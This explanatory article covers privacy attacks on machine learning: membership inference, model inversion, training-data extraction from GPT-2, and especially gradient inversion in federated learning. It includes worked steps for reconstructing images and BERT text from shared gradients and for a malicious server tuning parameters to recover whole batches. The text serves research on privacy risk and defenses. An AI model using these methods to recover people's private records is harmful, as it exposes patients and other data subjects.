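# Why Shared Model Parameters and Gradients Leak Information About Their Training Data

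## What is shared when a model or a gradient is shared, and what counts as a leak?

A machine learning model carries information about its training data. Someone who has the finished model, or a single gradient from the training process, can sometimes work out whether a given record was in the data, what the data set was like as a whole, or what a particular record contained. Researchers call such attempts privacy attacks or inference attacks. People often share a model to avoid sharing the data, and Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks that recover training data, observe that model owners tend to assume this is safe. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, criticizes the opposite assumption. He argues that European regulation treats releasing a model as about as risky as releasing its data, even though anyone who has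 only the model must still mount an attack, and most attacks look weaker in real conditions than in the literature. Both positions depend on what is shared and what counts as a leak.

### Parameters, loss and gradient

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, called parameters or weights. A very small one has two parameters, w and b:

f(x) = wx + b

Suppose a clinic uses it to predict y, the days a patient will spend in hospital, from x, the patient's number of earlier admissions. Training starts at w = 1 and b = 0. One patient had three earlier admissions and stayed five days, so x = 3 and y = 5, and the model predicts 3. The loss measures how bad a prediction is. Here we use half the squared error, so the loss is ½(3 − 5)² = 2.

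The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. For this loss the slope for w is (prediction − y) × x = −6, and the slope for b is prediction − y = −2. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way against its slope:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

The learning rate η is a small constant. With η = 0.05, the parameters become w = 1.3 and b = 0.1, the prediction rises to 4, and the loss falls from 2 to 0.5. Training repeats this step many times, normally averaging the gradients over a set of examples called a batch. Networks with billions of parameters use the same step. Anyone who sees the gradient (−6, −2) can divide −6 by −2 to recover x = 3, the patient's number of admissions. A more general form of this relation holds for the layers of a neural network.

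### What people hand over

The most familiar case is the finished model, which a developer may publish as a file of parameters or keep on a server for others to query. Its parameters result from very many training steps, so the traces of different examples overlap. The model's size also limits how much it can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, cite a language model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, whose training text took up about 7 terabytes. That file is too small to hold all of the text, but it can hold some of it.

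Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller and often more private data set. Its result can travel as an adapter, a small add-on to the original weights. In the method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced, the developer freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes with

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have rank 8, the adapter has 65,536 numbers for that layer, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which A starts at small random values and B at zero. The product BA initially contributes nothing, so any effect it has later comes from fine-tuning. If a fully fine-tuned model's original is public, anyone can isolate the effect of fine-tuning by subtracting the original weights from the new ones. An attacker with an adapter or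 a weight difference therefore has the effect of the small fine-tuning data set separated from that of the large pretraining data set.

In federated learning, participants share a third kind of object, an update sent during training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed the scheme at Google for data on phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the participating devices, called clients. Each client computes an update on its own data and returns it, and the server combines the updates into the next model.

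McMahan and colleagues describe two versions, and the difference between them matters for everything an attacker can later do. In FedSGD client k computes one gradient gₖ, averaged over all its local examples, at the parameters the server has just sent. The server then takes a single step,

w ← w − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ

where nₖ is the number of examples on client k and n is the total. In FedAvg the client takes several steps of its own and returns the parameters at which it arrives, and the server averages these with the same weights. A client with 600 examples that makes five passes over them in batches of 50 takes 60 steps before it sends anything. FedAvg needs far fewer rounds of communication, 10 to 100 times fewer in their experiments, and one pass with all the local data in a single batch turns it back into FedSGD.

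Suppose a client in the clinic example has data on the patient above (x = 3, y = 5) and another with x = 1 and y = 2. Under FedSGD, it sends the average of their gradients at w = 1 and b = 0, which is (−3.5, −1.5). Under FedAvg with batches of one, it uses the first patient's gradient to update the parameters to (1.3, 0.1), computes the second patient's gradient there, and returns the updated parameters (1.33, 0.13). The server can subtract the starting parameters and divide by −η to get (−6.6, −2.6), the sum of the two gradients, but the client computed the second gradient at (1.3, 0.1), which the server never received.

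McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. But they noted in a footnote that if a model's input is a list of which words occur in a text, the gradients for absent words are zero, and the non-zero ones reveal exactly which words the user has typed.

### What an attacker can see and do

*SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), which systematizes privacy attacks as games between an attacker and a challenger, sorts attackers by their access to the model. An attacker with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs, which may include a confidence for every possible label or only the top label. White-box access includes the parameters, and anyone with the model installed on their phone may have it. Grey-box access covers the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows which public model the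 developer fine-tuned. An attacker who manages to copy a model through its outputs can then use white-box methods on the copy. Most membership attacks also assume that the attacker has data similar to the training data and uses it to train reference models (or shadow models), which show how a model changes when a given record is in the training data.

The server in federated learning has more than white-box access, because it has both the parameters and each client's update to them. If the server is passive, it follows the protocol and its operator only inspects the updates. An active server departs from the protocol. Its operator can, for example, choose the parameters sent to clients at the start of each round so that the returned gradients reveal more. Results for an active server may therefore tell us little about a passive one.

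### The families of inference

Researchers do not always name these attacks consistently. *Inference Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lists papers that use "model inversion", "attribute inference" and "property inference" interchangeably, so the definitions below follow one of several usages.

Membership inference is deciding whether a given record was in the training set. Salem and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the clinical records of patients with an infectious disease. Membership alone reveals that a person was infected, because everyone in the data has the disease. Domingo-Ferrer notes that membership discloses much less when the records come from a mix of people.

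Property inference concerns the training set as a whole. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) mentions a classifier trained on bitcoin logs, from which an attacker could tell whether the machines that produced the logs had been patched against Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws. Domingo-Ferrer sees little threat to individuals from property inference, except in federated learning when a client's data all describe one person. For example, if the client is a phone holding its owner's health measurements, inferring a property of the data set reveals something about the owner.

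Model inversion means using a trained model to infer a hidden attribute of a person or an input typical of a class. Wu and colleagues cite work by Fredrikson and others in which an attacker used part of a patient's medical record and a model trained on similar records to infer the patient's genotype. An attacker inferring a typical input searches for an image that a face recognition model matches to a particular name with high confidence.

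Reconstruction attacks try to recover particular training examples. Reconstruction from a shared update is called gradient inversion. Wen and colleagues describe one such attack, Deep Leakage, in which the attacker starts with a random input and label, computes their gradient, and adjusts both until that gradient matches the one the client sent. Membership inference instead gives a yes-or-no answer about a record the attacker already has. An attacker could in principle use it to search for training examples by testing every possible record, but Domingo-Ferrer compares this to guessing a cryptographic key, which is already infeasible at 64 bits.

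Extraction is getting a generative model to output passages of its training data. According to *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), researchers used extraction to retrieve valid telephone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. "Model extraction" is a different attack, in which someone steals the model itself.

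### What the population alone would reveal

Some of these inferences would succeed even if the person concerned had never been in the data. In a parable from *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011), a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker, go up whether or not she took part. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) grant that people know more about such a smoker after the study, but deny that it leaked the smoker's information, because its effect on the smoker is the same with or without that person's record.

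This point mattered in practice when the US Census Bureau adopted a new privacy method. Critics showed that they could still predict voters' ethnicity from names and addresses about as accurately as before, and suggested that the protection might therefore be inadequate. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that these predictions rely on how surnames, places and ethnicity are related in the population, and that to object to them is "to define science to be a privacy attack". Similarly, one may dislike what an insurer does with a finding about smokers, but the finding is not evidence of a leak from Mary's record, because deleting that record would not help her.

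A leak about the training data therefore has to reveal more than the population alone would. The natural comparison is between a model trained with a record and one trained without it. Another approach compares an attacker's beliefs before and after seeing the model, but *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects that this counts anything anyone learns as a violation, including the link between smoking and cancer.

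Experiments that omit the baseline can be very misleading. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) compared four black-box attacks on hidden attributes with imputation, which fills in the missing value from known correlations without consulting the model. On two data sets, imputation beat three of the attacks and roughly matched the fourth. The attacks often guessed correctly, but in those settings access to the model barely improved the guesses.

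Salem and colleagues express the correction as an attacker's advantage:

advantage = (P − G) / (1 − G)

Here P is the attacker's success rate and G is the rate achievable without the model. If 90% of a group has some attribute, guessing "yes" every time succeeds 90% of the time, so an attack with 92% success has an advantage of only 0.2. The result depends on whose knowledge is used to set G. The fact that smoking causes cancer counts as leakage if G is the success rate of someone who has never heard it, but not if G is the rate of someone who knows the population well.

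The same difficulty arises in deciding what a language model has memorised. Morris and colleagues point out that a model may correctly answer "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" because the answer was in its training text or because it can do arithmetic, and the output alone does not show which. They measure memorisation in bits, by how much shorter a description of the text becomes when the trained model is available as well as a reference model that represents the population. If a sentence takes 60 bits to describe with the reference model alone and 20 with both, the trained model holds 40 bits about that sentence beyond general knowledge. In practice the reference is another, larger language model, so the baseline is an approximation.

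### Scoring an attack

The baseline is easier to set up in membership inference, because the experimenter can draw members and non-members from the same population. The attack gives every record a score, and the attacker labels those above some threshold as members. The true positive rate is the share of members labeled as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members labeled as members. AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

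AUC is an average, so it can be close to the 0.5 of random guessing even when an attack identifies some members with certainty. Suppose two attacks each try to distinguish 1,000 members from 1,000 non-members. Attack A identifies ten members with certainty and ranks everyone else at random, so its AUC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. Attack B identifies 200 non-members with certainty and ranks everyone else at random, so its AUC is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If each attack is allowed one false accusation, a false positive rate of 0.1%, Attack A finds about eleven members and Attack B finds about one.

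Attack B resembles a real case. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack, which treats a low loss as a sign of membership, on an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures. The attack was right 60% of the time overall. It was right only 48% of the time among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where membership should have been most likely, but it correctly ruled out membership every time among the 1% with the highest loss. Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, and *LeakBoost* (2026) treats that as the convention, with AUC as a supplement. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% can be too high, because an attacker who screens a million people to find 1,000 members would wrongly identify about 999 others as members.

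### Differential privacy

The comparison between training with and without a record also underlies the standard formal definition of privacy. Differential privacy requires that adding or removing any one record change the probability of any output by at most a set factor. In Dwork's formulation, a randomised procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for all data sets D and D′ that differ in at most one record and for every set S of possible outputs,

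Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

For a model, K is the whole training procedure and its output is the parameters, or every update if the attacker sees those too. The probabilities come from randomness inside K, typically added noise, not from assumptions about the data or what the attacker already knows. A small ε means the two probabilities are nearly equal. A common relaxation adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side. *An information theorist’s tour of differential privacy* (2025) states this version as a limit on an attacker's two kinds of error. It follows that the true positive rate of any membership attack is at most e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ.

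Mary's premiums can still rise under this definition, as Dwork intended. An attacker can also still learn about the data set as a whole, because a fact about thousands of records hardly depends on any one of them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that several papers report negative results from using differential privacy as a defense against property inference.

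## Why does a gradient contain the data it was computed from?

In the clinic model, a single division recovered a patient's number of earlier admissions from the gradient. The same division works in a neural network, because each neuron in a fully connected layer is a clinic model with more inputs. The neuron takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), multiplies each by its own weight, and adds a bias:

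z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Later layers turn z into a prediction. Everything that happens between z and the loss, however complicated, enters the neuron's gradient as one number, c, the slope of the loss with respect to z. Raising the weight wᵢ a little raises z at the rate xᵢ, and raising the bias raises z at the rate 1. The chain rule multiplies these rates by c:

gradient for the weights = c × x

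gradient for the bias = c

Dividing the gradient for a neuron's weights by the gradient for its bias gives the neuron's input, x. Suppose x is (2, −1, 3) and the bias gradient, c, is 0.4. The client then sends cx = (0.8, −0.4, 1.2) for the weights and 0.4 for the bias. The server's operator divides each of the three weight gradients by 0.4 and recovers (2, −1, 3), without needing to know the label or anything about the later layers.

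*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) derives the ratio in this form and shows where it fails. Many networks pass each neuron's output z through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. If z is negative, a small change in it doesn't affect the loss, so c is zero and the ratio is undefined. But when the gradient comes from one example, every neuron in the layer with a non-zero c gives the same x, so one such neuron is enough to recover it.

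Soon after federated learning was introduced, Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* that an earlier scheme for collaborative training could leak local data to a server that followed the protocol. They proposed encryption that lets the server add up gradients without reading them. Their proof of recovery covered a single neuron or layer. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, extended the proof to a fully connected layer with a bias anywhere in a network, whatever the other layers and the loss function. If all the layers are fully connected and at least one has a bias, an attacker can work back to the original input without any search. This is proven for every stage of training, provided that the gradient comes from one example and each layer has some neuron with a non-zero slope.

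Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, show that when the gradient is averaged over a batch, the ratio becomes a weighted combination of the examples' inputs, with weights that add up to one. The two clinic patients had three admissions and one, and their averaged gradient was (−3.5, −1.5). Its ratio is 2.33, which is neither patient's number of admissions.

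The ratio also returns only the input to that layer, which is the data itself only if the layer comes first. Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers rather than fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. The filter's gradient adds up contributions from every position, so even for a single image the ratio mixes many patches. Fully connected layers tend to come at the end, where the ratio gives the features that earlier layers have computed. *ARES* (2026) describes the remaining problem of recovering the image from its features. Many images may fit the same features, partly because ReLUs have set some of the values to zero, so a search guided by the features alone can settle on the wrong image.

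### Words and labels

Practically every language model begins with an embedding layer, a table with one row of adjustable numbers for each word in the vocabulary. Looking up a word is equivalent to multiplying the table by a list that has a 1 in that word's place and 0 everywhere else. The gradient is again a slope times the input, so it is zero in the row of every word that did not occur in the batch. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) used the nonzero rows to identify the words in a batch. This is the same leak that McMahan and colleagues had mentioned in their footnote about typed words, here occurring in the embedding layer.

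Melis and colleagues used the leak to build a membership test. They split a data set between an attacker and a target, who trained a model together, and the attacker listed the non-zero rows in each of the target's updates. If every word of a review appeared in one list, the attacker labeled the review a member. This test never misses a member, because a member's words are always in the list for its own batch. It does produce false alarms, which become more common as larger batches make the lists longer. On reviews of health services, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, 92% of the attacker's positive answers were right when batches held 32 reviews, and 62% when they held 512. The test works equally well on other data that a model looks up in a table. With 30,000 New York locations in place of words, 99% of positive answers were right for batches of 100 people's location histories. The non-zero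 rows show an attacker which words a batch contains, but not their order.

Labels leak through the other end of the network. A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, worked out its slope with respect to the score of class i, where pᵢ is that class's probability:

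slope = pᵢ − 1 if i is the correct class

slope = pᵢ for every other class

The first expression is negative and the second is positive because the probability is between 0 and 1. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the first class is correct, the slopes are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3.

The gradient the client sends for each score's weights is that score's slope times the activations entering the layer. After a ReLU or a sigmoid (a smooth S-shaped function), these activations cannot be negative, so the correct class is the one whose weights have a negative gradient. With other activation functions, the correct class's gradient points the opposite way from all the others. If the layer has biases, their gradient is the slopes themselves, −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, from which the attacker also learns how confident the model was in each class.

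Zhao and colleagues' rule does not depend on the architecture or on how far training has gone, but it requires a separate gradient for each example. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that later extensions to batches could find which labels were present, but not how many images had each label.

### Early attacks on collaborative training

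Before 2019, attacks on convolutional networks mostly recovered less than the training examples themselves. In *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017), the attacker is a participant rather than the server. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, pairs a generator, which produces images, with a discriminator, which tries to distinguish them from real ones. In this attack, the shared model serves as the discriminator. Suppose only the victim has images of class A. The attacker downloads the shared model and trains a generator until the model assigns its images to class A. The attacker then labels those images as a different class, C, trains the model on them and uploads the result. The victim's next round of training has to separate the real images from the fakes, which puts finer detail about class A into the shared model.

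Hitaj and colleagues ran the attack on handwritten digits and on 400 photographs of 40 people's faces. The generated images looked much like the victim's images, and the attack still worked when participants added noise calibrated to protect single records. The researchers acknowledged that the generated faces were not photographs from the training set, and that readers might disagree about whether they violated anyone's privacy.

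Melis and colleagues thought the GAN attack mostly did not reveal specific training data. Images of a handwritten 9 all look alike, as do photographs of one person, so any accurate picture of the class will resemble the training images. When they used a GAN against a model that classified faces by gender, it produced a generic female face, from which nobody could tell whether a particular woman's photograph had been in the data. They also knew of no deployed system in which one participant held all the data for a class, as the attack requires. Their first objection is the population baseline again, and it seems right for digits. It is weaker for faces when each class is one person, because the attacker may never have seen that person.

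Melis and colleagues looked for information unrelated to the model's task. While a model was learning to classify gender, their attacker could tell which of the target's batches contained people wearing sunglasses, with an AUC of 1.0, although sunglasses and gender were almost uncorrelated in the data. They found that the lower layers had learned to separate images by such incidental features. Since a layer's gradient is a product of slopes and features, the update also contains features that are useless for the task.

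### Gradient matching

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, set out to recover the examples themselves, including from networks where a simple ratio would not reveal them. The server's operator can compute the gradient that any guessed example would have produced and compare it with the one the client returned. Matching the two gives one equation per parameter, and the unknowns are the image's pixels. A network for images usually has more parameters than an image has pixels, so there are more equations than unknowns. Geiping and colleagues caution that the equations can still be hard to solve because they are not linear.

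The attack has four steps:

1. Fill a dummy input x′ and a dummy label y′ with random numbers.
2. Run them through the network F with the client's parameters W, and compute the dummy gradient ∇W′ = ∂ℓ(F(x′, W), y′)/∂W, where ℓ is the loss.
3. Compute D = ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖², the sum of the squared differences between the dummy gradient and the client's gradient ∇W.
4. Change x′ and y′ a little in the direction that lowers D, leave W as it is, and go back to step 2.

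The objective is to find the x′ and y′ that minimize D. This means adjusting the data while keeping the parameters fixed, the reverse of ordinary training.

The clinic model shows the search on a small scale. At w = 1 and b = 0, the client's gradient was (−6, −2). A dummy patient with one admission and a stay of two days gives (−1, −1), so D = 25 + 1 = 26. Two admissions and four days give (−4, −2) and D = 4. Only a patient with three admissions and a stay of five days gives D = 0.

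Step 4 requires second derivatives. To lower D, the attacker needs to know how D changes with each pixel of x′. D depends on x′ through ∇W′, which is already a derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters, so differentiating it with respect to the pixels gives a second derivative of the loss. A ReLU makes this harder because its slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the dummy gradient can jump as x′ changes. Zhu and colleagues used the L-BFGS optimizer, which estimates D's curvature from its previous steps. Geiping and colleagues point out that this amounts to approximating a third derivative of the loss.

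Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLUs in their image network with sigmoids and removed the strides, which shrink the image by making a filter skip positions. They initialized the weights at random and did not train them. The images came from four collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), small pictures of everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-100), and faces (LFW). The search ran for up to 1,200 iterations.

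On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, the mean squared error of the recovered pixels was below 0.03 on all four collections. An error of 0.03 means that a pixel is typically off by about 0.17, and Zhu and colleagues describe the recovered images as almost identical to the originals. The earlier GAN-based method used for comparison had errors above 0.2. A uniformly mid-gray picture has an error of at most 0.25, so that method recovered very little pixel-level detail. However, it was built to produce look-alikes, so it was bound to do badly in a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

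"Deep Leakage from Gradients" tested its text attack on BERT, a language model that learns by predicting words hidden from it. An optimizer can't adjust words in small steps, so the attack searched over embeddings, the vectors that represent words, and then replaced each recovered embedding with the nearest one in the model's table. In the paper's example, the attack started from gibberish and tried to recover three sentences from a machine learning conference's website. By the twentieth iteration, the phrase "annual conference" had appeared in one of them, and by the thirtieth all three were close to the originals apart from small errors in how the words split into pieces. The embedding gradients alone would have revealed the words but not their order, which gradient matching recovered.

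These results were striking, but the experiments covered a narrow range of conditions. Zhu and colleagues wrote that the attack could happen at any time during training, because the algorithm does not depend on how far training has gone. However, all their experiments used random weights. They did not test unaltered networks with ReLUs and strides either. The method worked only for images of up to 64 × 64 pixels and batches of up to eight, and they tested it on only three sentences, too few to estimate a success rate. The depth of the networks is also in some doubt. Zhu and colleagues name ResNet-56, which has 56 layers, as their image model, but Geiping and colleagues, who worked from the published code, credit them with results on a four-layer network and found no tangible results for deeper ones.

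The joint search for image and label was also less reliable than the examples suggested. When Zhao and colleagues repeated it 1,000 times on small random networks, it found the wrong label about 10% of the time for handwritten digits and 21% for faces of 5,749 people. Their sign rule found the correct label every time. With the label fixed in advance, the search only had to find the image, and it recovered accurate images more often.

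### Trained and deeper networks

To test how training affects the attack, Geiping and colleagues used 100 small images from CIFAR-10, another collection of images of everyday objects. They attacked two networks, each with random weights and with trained weights. They measured reconstruction quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, this is −10 × log₁₀(mean squared error), so a mean squared error of 0.03 is about 15 decibels, and each additional 10 decibels cuts the error to a tenth.

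| Attack | Small smooth network, random weights | Same network, trained | ResNet, random weights | Same ResNet, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance with L-BFGS, as in Zhu and colleagues | 46.25 | 13.24 | 10.29 | 6.90 |
| Cosine distance, as in Geiping and colleagues | 18.00 | 18.08 | 19.83 | 13.95 |

The squared-distance attack worked very well on the untrained ResNet, the setting for which Zhu and colleagues had designed it. It failed completely on the same network after training, even though Geiping and colleagues allowed it several restarts.

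Their own attack rests on a distinction between a gradient's length and its direction. A trained model already predicts many examples well, so their gradients are short. The length mostly reflects how well the model fits the example, and Geiping and colleagues argued that the information about the image lies in the direction. They therefore replaced the squared distance with the cosine distance:

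1 − (∇W′ · ∇W) / (‖∇W′‖ ‖∇W‖)

This is zero whenever the two gradients point the same way, regardless of length. In the clinic model, (−6, −2) and (−3, −1) point the same way, and both give three admissions. The length adds only information about the hospital stay, which corresponds to the label. Geiping and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had the label from Zhao and colleagues' rule.

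They added a prior, meaning a preference for results that look like natural images. It penalizes total variation, the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels, which discourages speckle. They also changed the optimizer to Adam, a standard method for training networks, and used only the sign of each slope. The prior mattered least. On a trained ResNet-18, the full attack reached 20.1 decibels, compared with 20.0 without the prior, 15.1 with squared distance instead of cosine, and 5.1 with L-BFGS instead of Adam. Much of the earlier failure on realistic networks was therefore a failure of optimization, since the gradient contained the information but the older search did not find it.

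Geiping and colleagues recovered recognizable photographs from the gradients of a trained ResNet-152, so the network's 152 layers offered little protection. They tested every thousandth image in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, rather than hand-picking successes. Results varied widely, from a clear picture of two fish to almost nothing of a black swan. Networks are not trained on validation images, so this leak does not come from memorization. A gradient depends on the image it was computed from, even if the model has never seen that image before.

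Some details in the recovered pictures did not come from the client's image, though. One bird came out with bluer feathers than it really had, and an owl with unusually large eyes, because the search drifted towards features typical of the class in the model's training data. Objects were out of place or appeared twice, and the lettering on an ambulance was unreadable. An investigator who saw such a picture could be fairly sure of its subject, but the details would be unreliable.

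Huang and colleagues then found that the attack used more information than its description suggested. Many deep networks use batch normalization, which rescales a layer's inputs by the mean and variance of the current batch. The published code gave the attacker the exact mean and variance of the client's private batch, which federated learning does not require clients to share. When the attacker had to estimate them from averages over all the training data, the reconstructions of a batch of 16 small images lost some detail, and that of a single ImageNet photograph became unrecognizable. The original assumption remains fair for networks that don't use batch normalization, or that use fixed values in place of the batch's own, but the most alarming reconstructions in this literature relied on information that a real server might lack.

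Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, reached a similar view after testing the main families of attack. They call gradient matching the most practical because it needs neither a pretrained image generator nor an altered model, but they find its results unsatisfactory. The results get worse as images get larger and as the model improves. They explain the second effect by noting that a well-trained model gives different examples more similar gradients, so a match is weaker evidence of which example was used. They also found that clients who take several local steps, as in FedAvg, resist the attack. Geiping and colleagues had seen no loss of quality even after 100 local steps, but they used one image and an untrained network.

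Recent work combines the search with the exact ratio. For a batch of two examples, every ratio from a fully connected layer lies on the straight line through the two inputs to that layer. For three examples, it lies on the plane through the three inputs. Bouros and Liavas add a penalty to Geiping and colleagues' objective for each layer where the dummy examples stray from the line or plane. This made the reconstructions substantially more accurate in some of their settings.

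## How many examples can be recovered from one shared update?

Averaging a gradient over a batch prevents at least the simple ratio from recovering individual examples. Take the earlier neuron, with input x₁ = (2, −1, 3) and slope c = 0.4, and add a second example, x₂ = (0, 5, 1), with c = −0.1. The weight gradients add up to (0.8, −0.9, 1.1) and the bias gradients to 0.3. Averaging halves these sums but leaves their ratio at about (2.7, −3, 3.7). This matches neither example, and its second entry, −3, doesn't lie between theirs, −1 and 5. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi point out that slopes of opposite sign can push the ratio outside the range of real data.

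A ReLU can prevent this mixing. If an example makes a neuron's value negative before the ReLU, the example contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. So if x₁ activates some other neuron and x₂ does not, the ratio at that neuron is exactly (2, −1, 3). The same holds in a batch of 100 if the other 99 examples leave the neuron inactive. Researchers call an example isolated when it is the only one in the batch that activates a neuron.

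Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi found that neurons isolate examples far more often than chance would predict, because real images resemble one another. If every neuron fired for a random half of the examples, the chance that exactly one example in a batch of 100 activated a given neuron would be about 10⁻²⁸. With real images, a neuron whose weights happen to line up with the average image fires for almost all of them. A neuron whose weights point the other way isolates examples because it fires only for a few unusual images.

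### The convex hull bound

A neuron fires only for inputs on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate an example only if the boundary separates that example from the rest of the batch. Suppose a clinic plots each patient by age and number of admissions, and four patients form a square with a fifth in the middle. A straight line can separate any one corner from the other patients, but not the middle patient. The convex hull of the examples is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, and a neuron can isolate only the hull's corners, or vertices. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi credit Diana and others with proving in 2025 that the number of vertices limits how many examples any method can recover by isolation alone.

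The limit is tightest for records with few fields. With one field, such as the number of admissions, at most two patients qualify, those with the most and the fewest. For records with two fields spread evenly over a disk, the number of vertices grows as the cube root of the batch size, so a batch eight times as large has only about twice as many. The bound is much looser for images, which have thousands of pixels, but some neuron's boundary still has to separate an image from the rest of the batch. Boenisch and others chose weights that made activation rare, and with 1,000 neurons they recovered only about half of a batch of 100.

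### Using the rank of the gradient

SPEAR (2024) and SPEAR++ (2025) do not need isolated examples. Both methods use the fact that every neuron's weight gradient is a combination of the same inputs. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and the batch has 20 images, the 1,000 weight gradients all lie in a 20-dimensional space. The layer's gradient then has a rank of 20, and Bouros and Liavas note that an attacker can usually read the batch size from the rank.

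Standard linear algebra finds this space, but infinitely many sets of 20 vectors span it, and the attacker needs the set made up of the images. Because of the ReLUs, writing the gradient in terms of the true images gives a slope of exactly zero wherever an image left a neuron inactive. A wrong set of vectors would almost never produce so many zeros, so the attacker searches for the set that does.

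According to Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, SPEAR exactly reconstructs batches of up to about 25 ImageNet-sized images. They report that SPEAR++ reaches about 65 examples with 1,000 neurons and fails at 150. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, say this line of work has recovered batches of up to 200, but only when the batch is smaller than the number of input fields. This condition is easily met for images but rarely for tables of records. The method also depends on zeros produced by the activation function, so its guarantee does not carry over directly to functions that produce few of them.

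### Subtracting what is already known

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi used isolation to get past the convex hull bound. Suppose some neuron isolates x₁. The server's operator knows the model, so they can calculate x₁'s contribution to the first neuron's gradient, which is (0.8, −0.4, 1.2) for the weights and 0.4 for the bias. Subtracting this from the sums leaves (0, −0.5, −0.1) for the weights and −0.1 for the bias. Dividing the first by the second gives (0, 5, 1), which is x₂.

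In a larger batch, each subtraction can leave another example as the only one still contributing to some neuron's gradient, and the attacker repeats the procedure until no neuron isolates a new example. In the clinic's square of patients, removing the corner patients exposes the one in the middle. The same procedure decodes a family of error-correcting codes, in which a receiver reconstructs a message from overlapping sums of its parts.

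Subtracting a mixture by mistake would corrupt every later step, so the attacker first runs each candidate through the model with every possible label and compares the predicted bias gradient with the observed one. Only a genuine example matches exactly, and only with its true label, so the attacker can confirm the recovery and learn the label without seeing the client's data.

The experiments used a two-layer network with 1,000 ReLU neurons, a fully connected first layer and random weights. The table shows the average share of the examples that the operator of a passive server could recover from one gradient. HARUS is a collection of smartphone motion records with 561 fields each.

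| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| HARUS | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The attack recovers exact copies, unlike gradient matching, which produces blurry approximations. But the recovery rate falls abruptly once the batch is too large for the chain of subtractions to continue. In one batch of 256, the attack recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 examples in successive rounds, then stalled at a total of 61.

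The attack recovers unusual images first because they activate neurons that are rarely active. In these experiments, those images were visibly darker than the rest. A low average recovery rate may therefore understate the risk to someone whose record is unusual.

### What an active server gains

The operator of an active server chooses the parameters that clients receive, and so has some control over which examples activate which neurons. When Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi adjusted the first layer so that more neurons responded to only a few examples each, they recovered 98% of a batch of 300 ImageNet images. With one batch of similar data to guide the adjustment, they recovered every record in HARUS batches of up to 512. Without that guidance, they recovered only 11% of a HARUS batch of 300. Even with guidance, the rate for CIFAR-10 fell to 47% at a batch size of 1,024.

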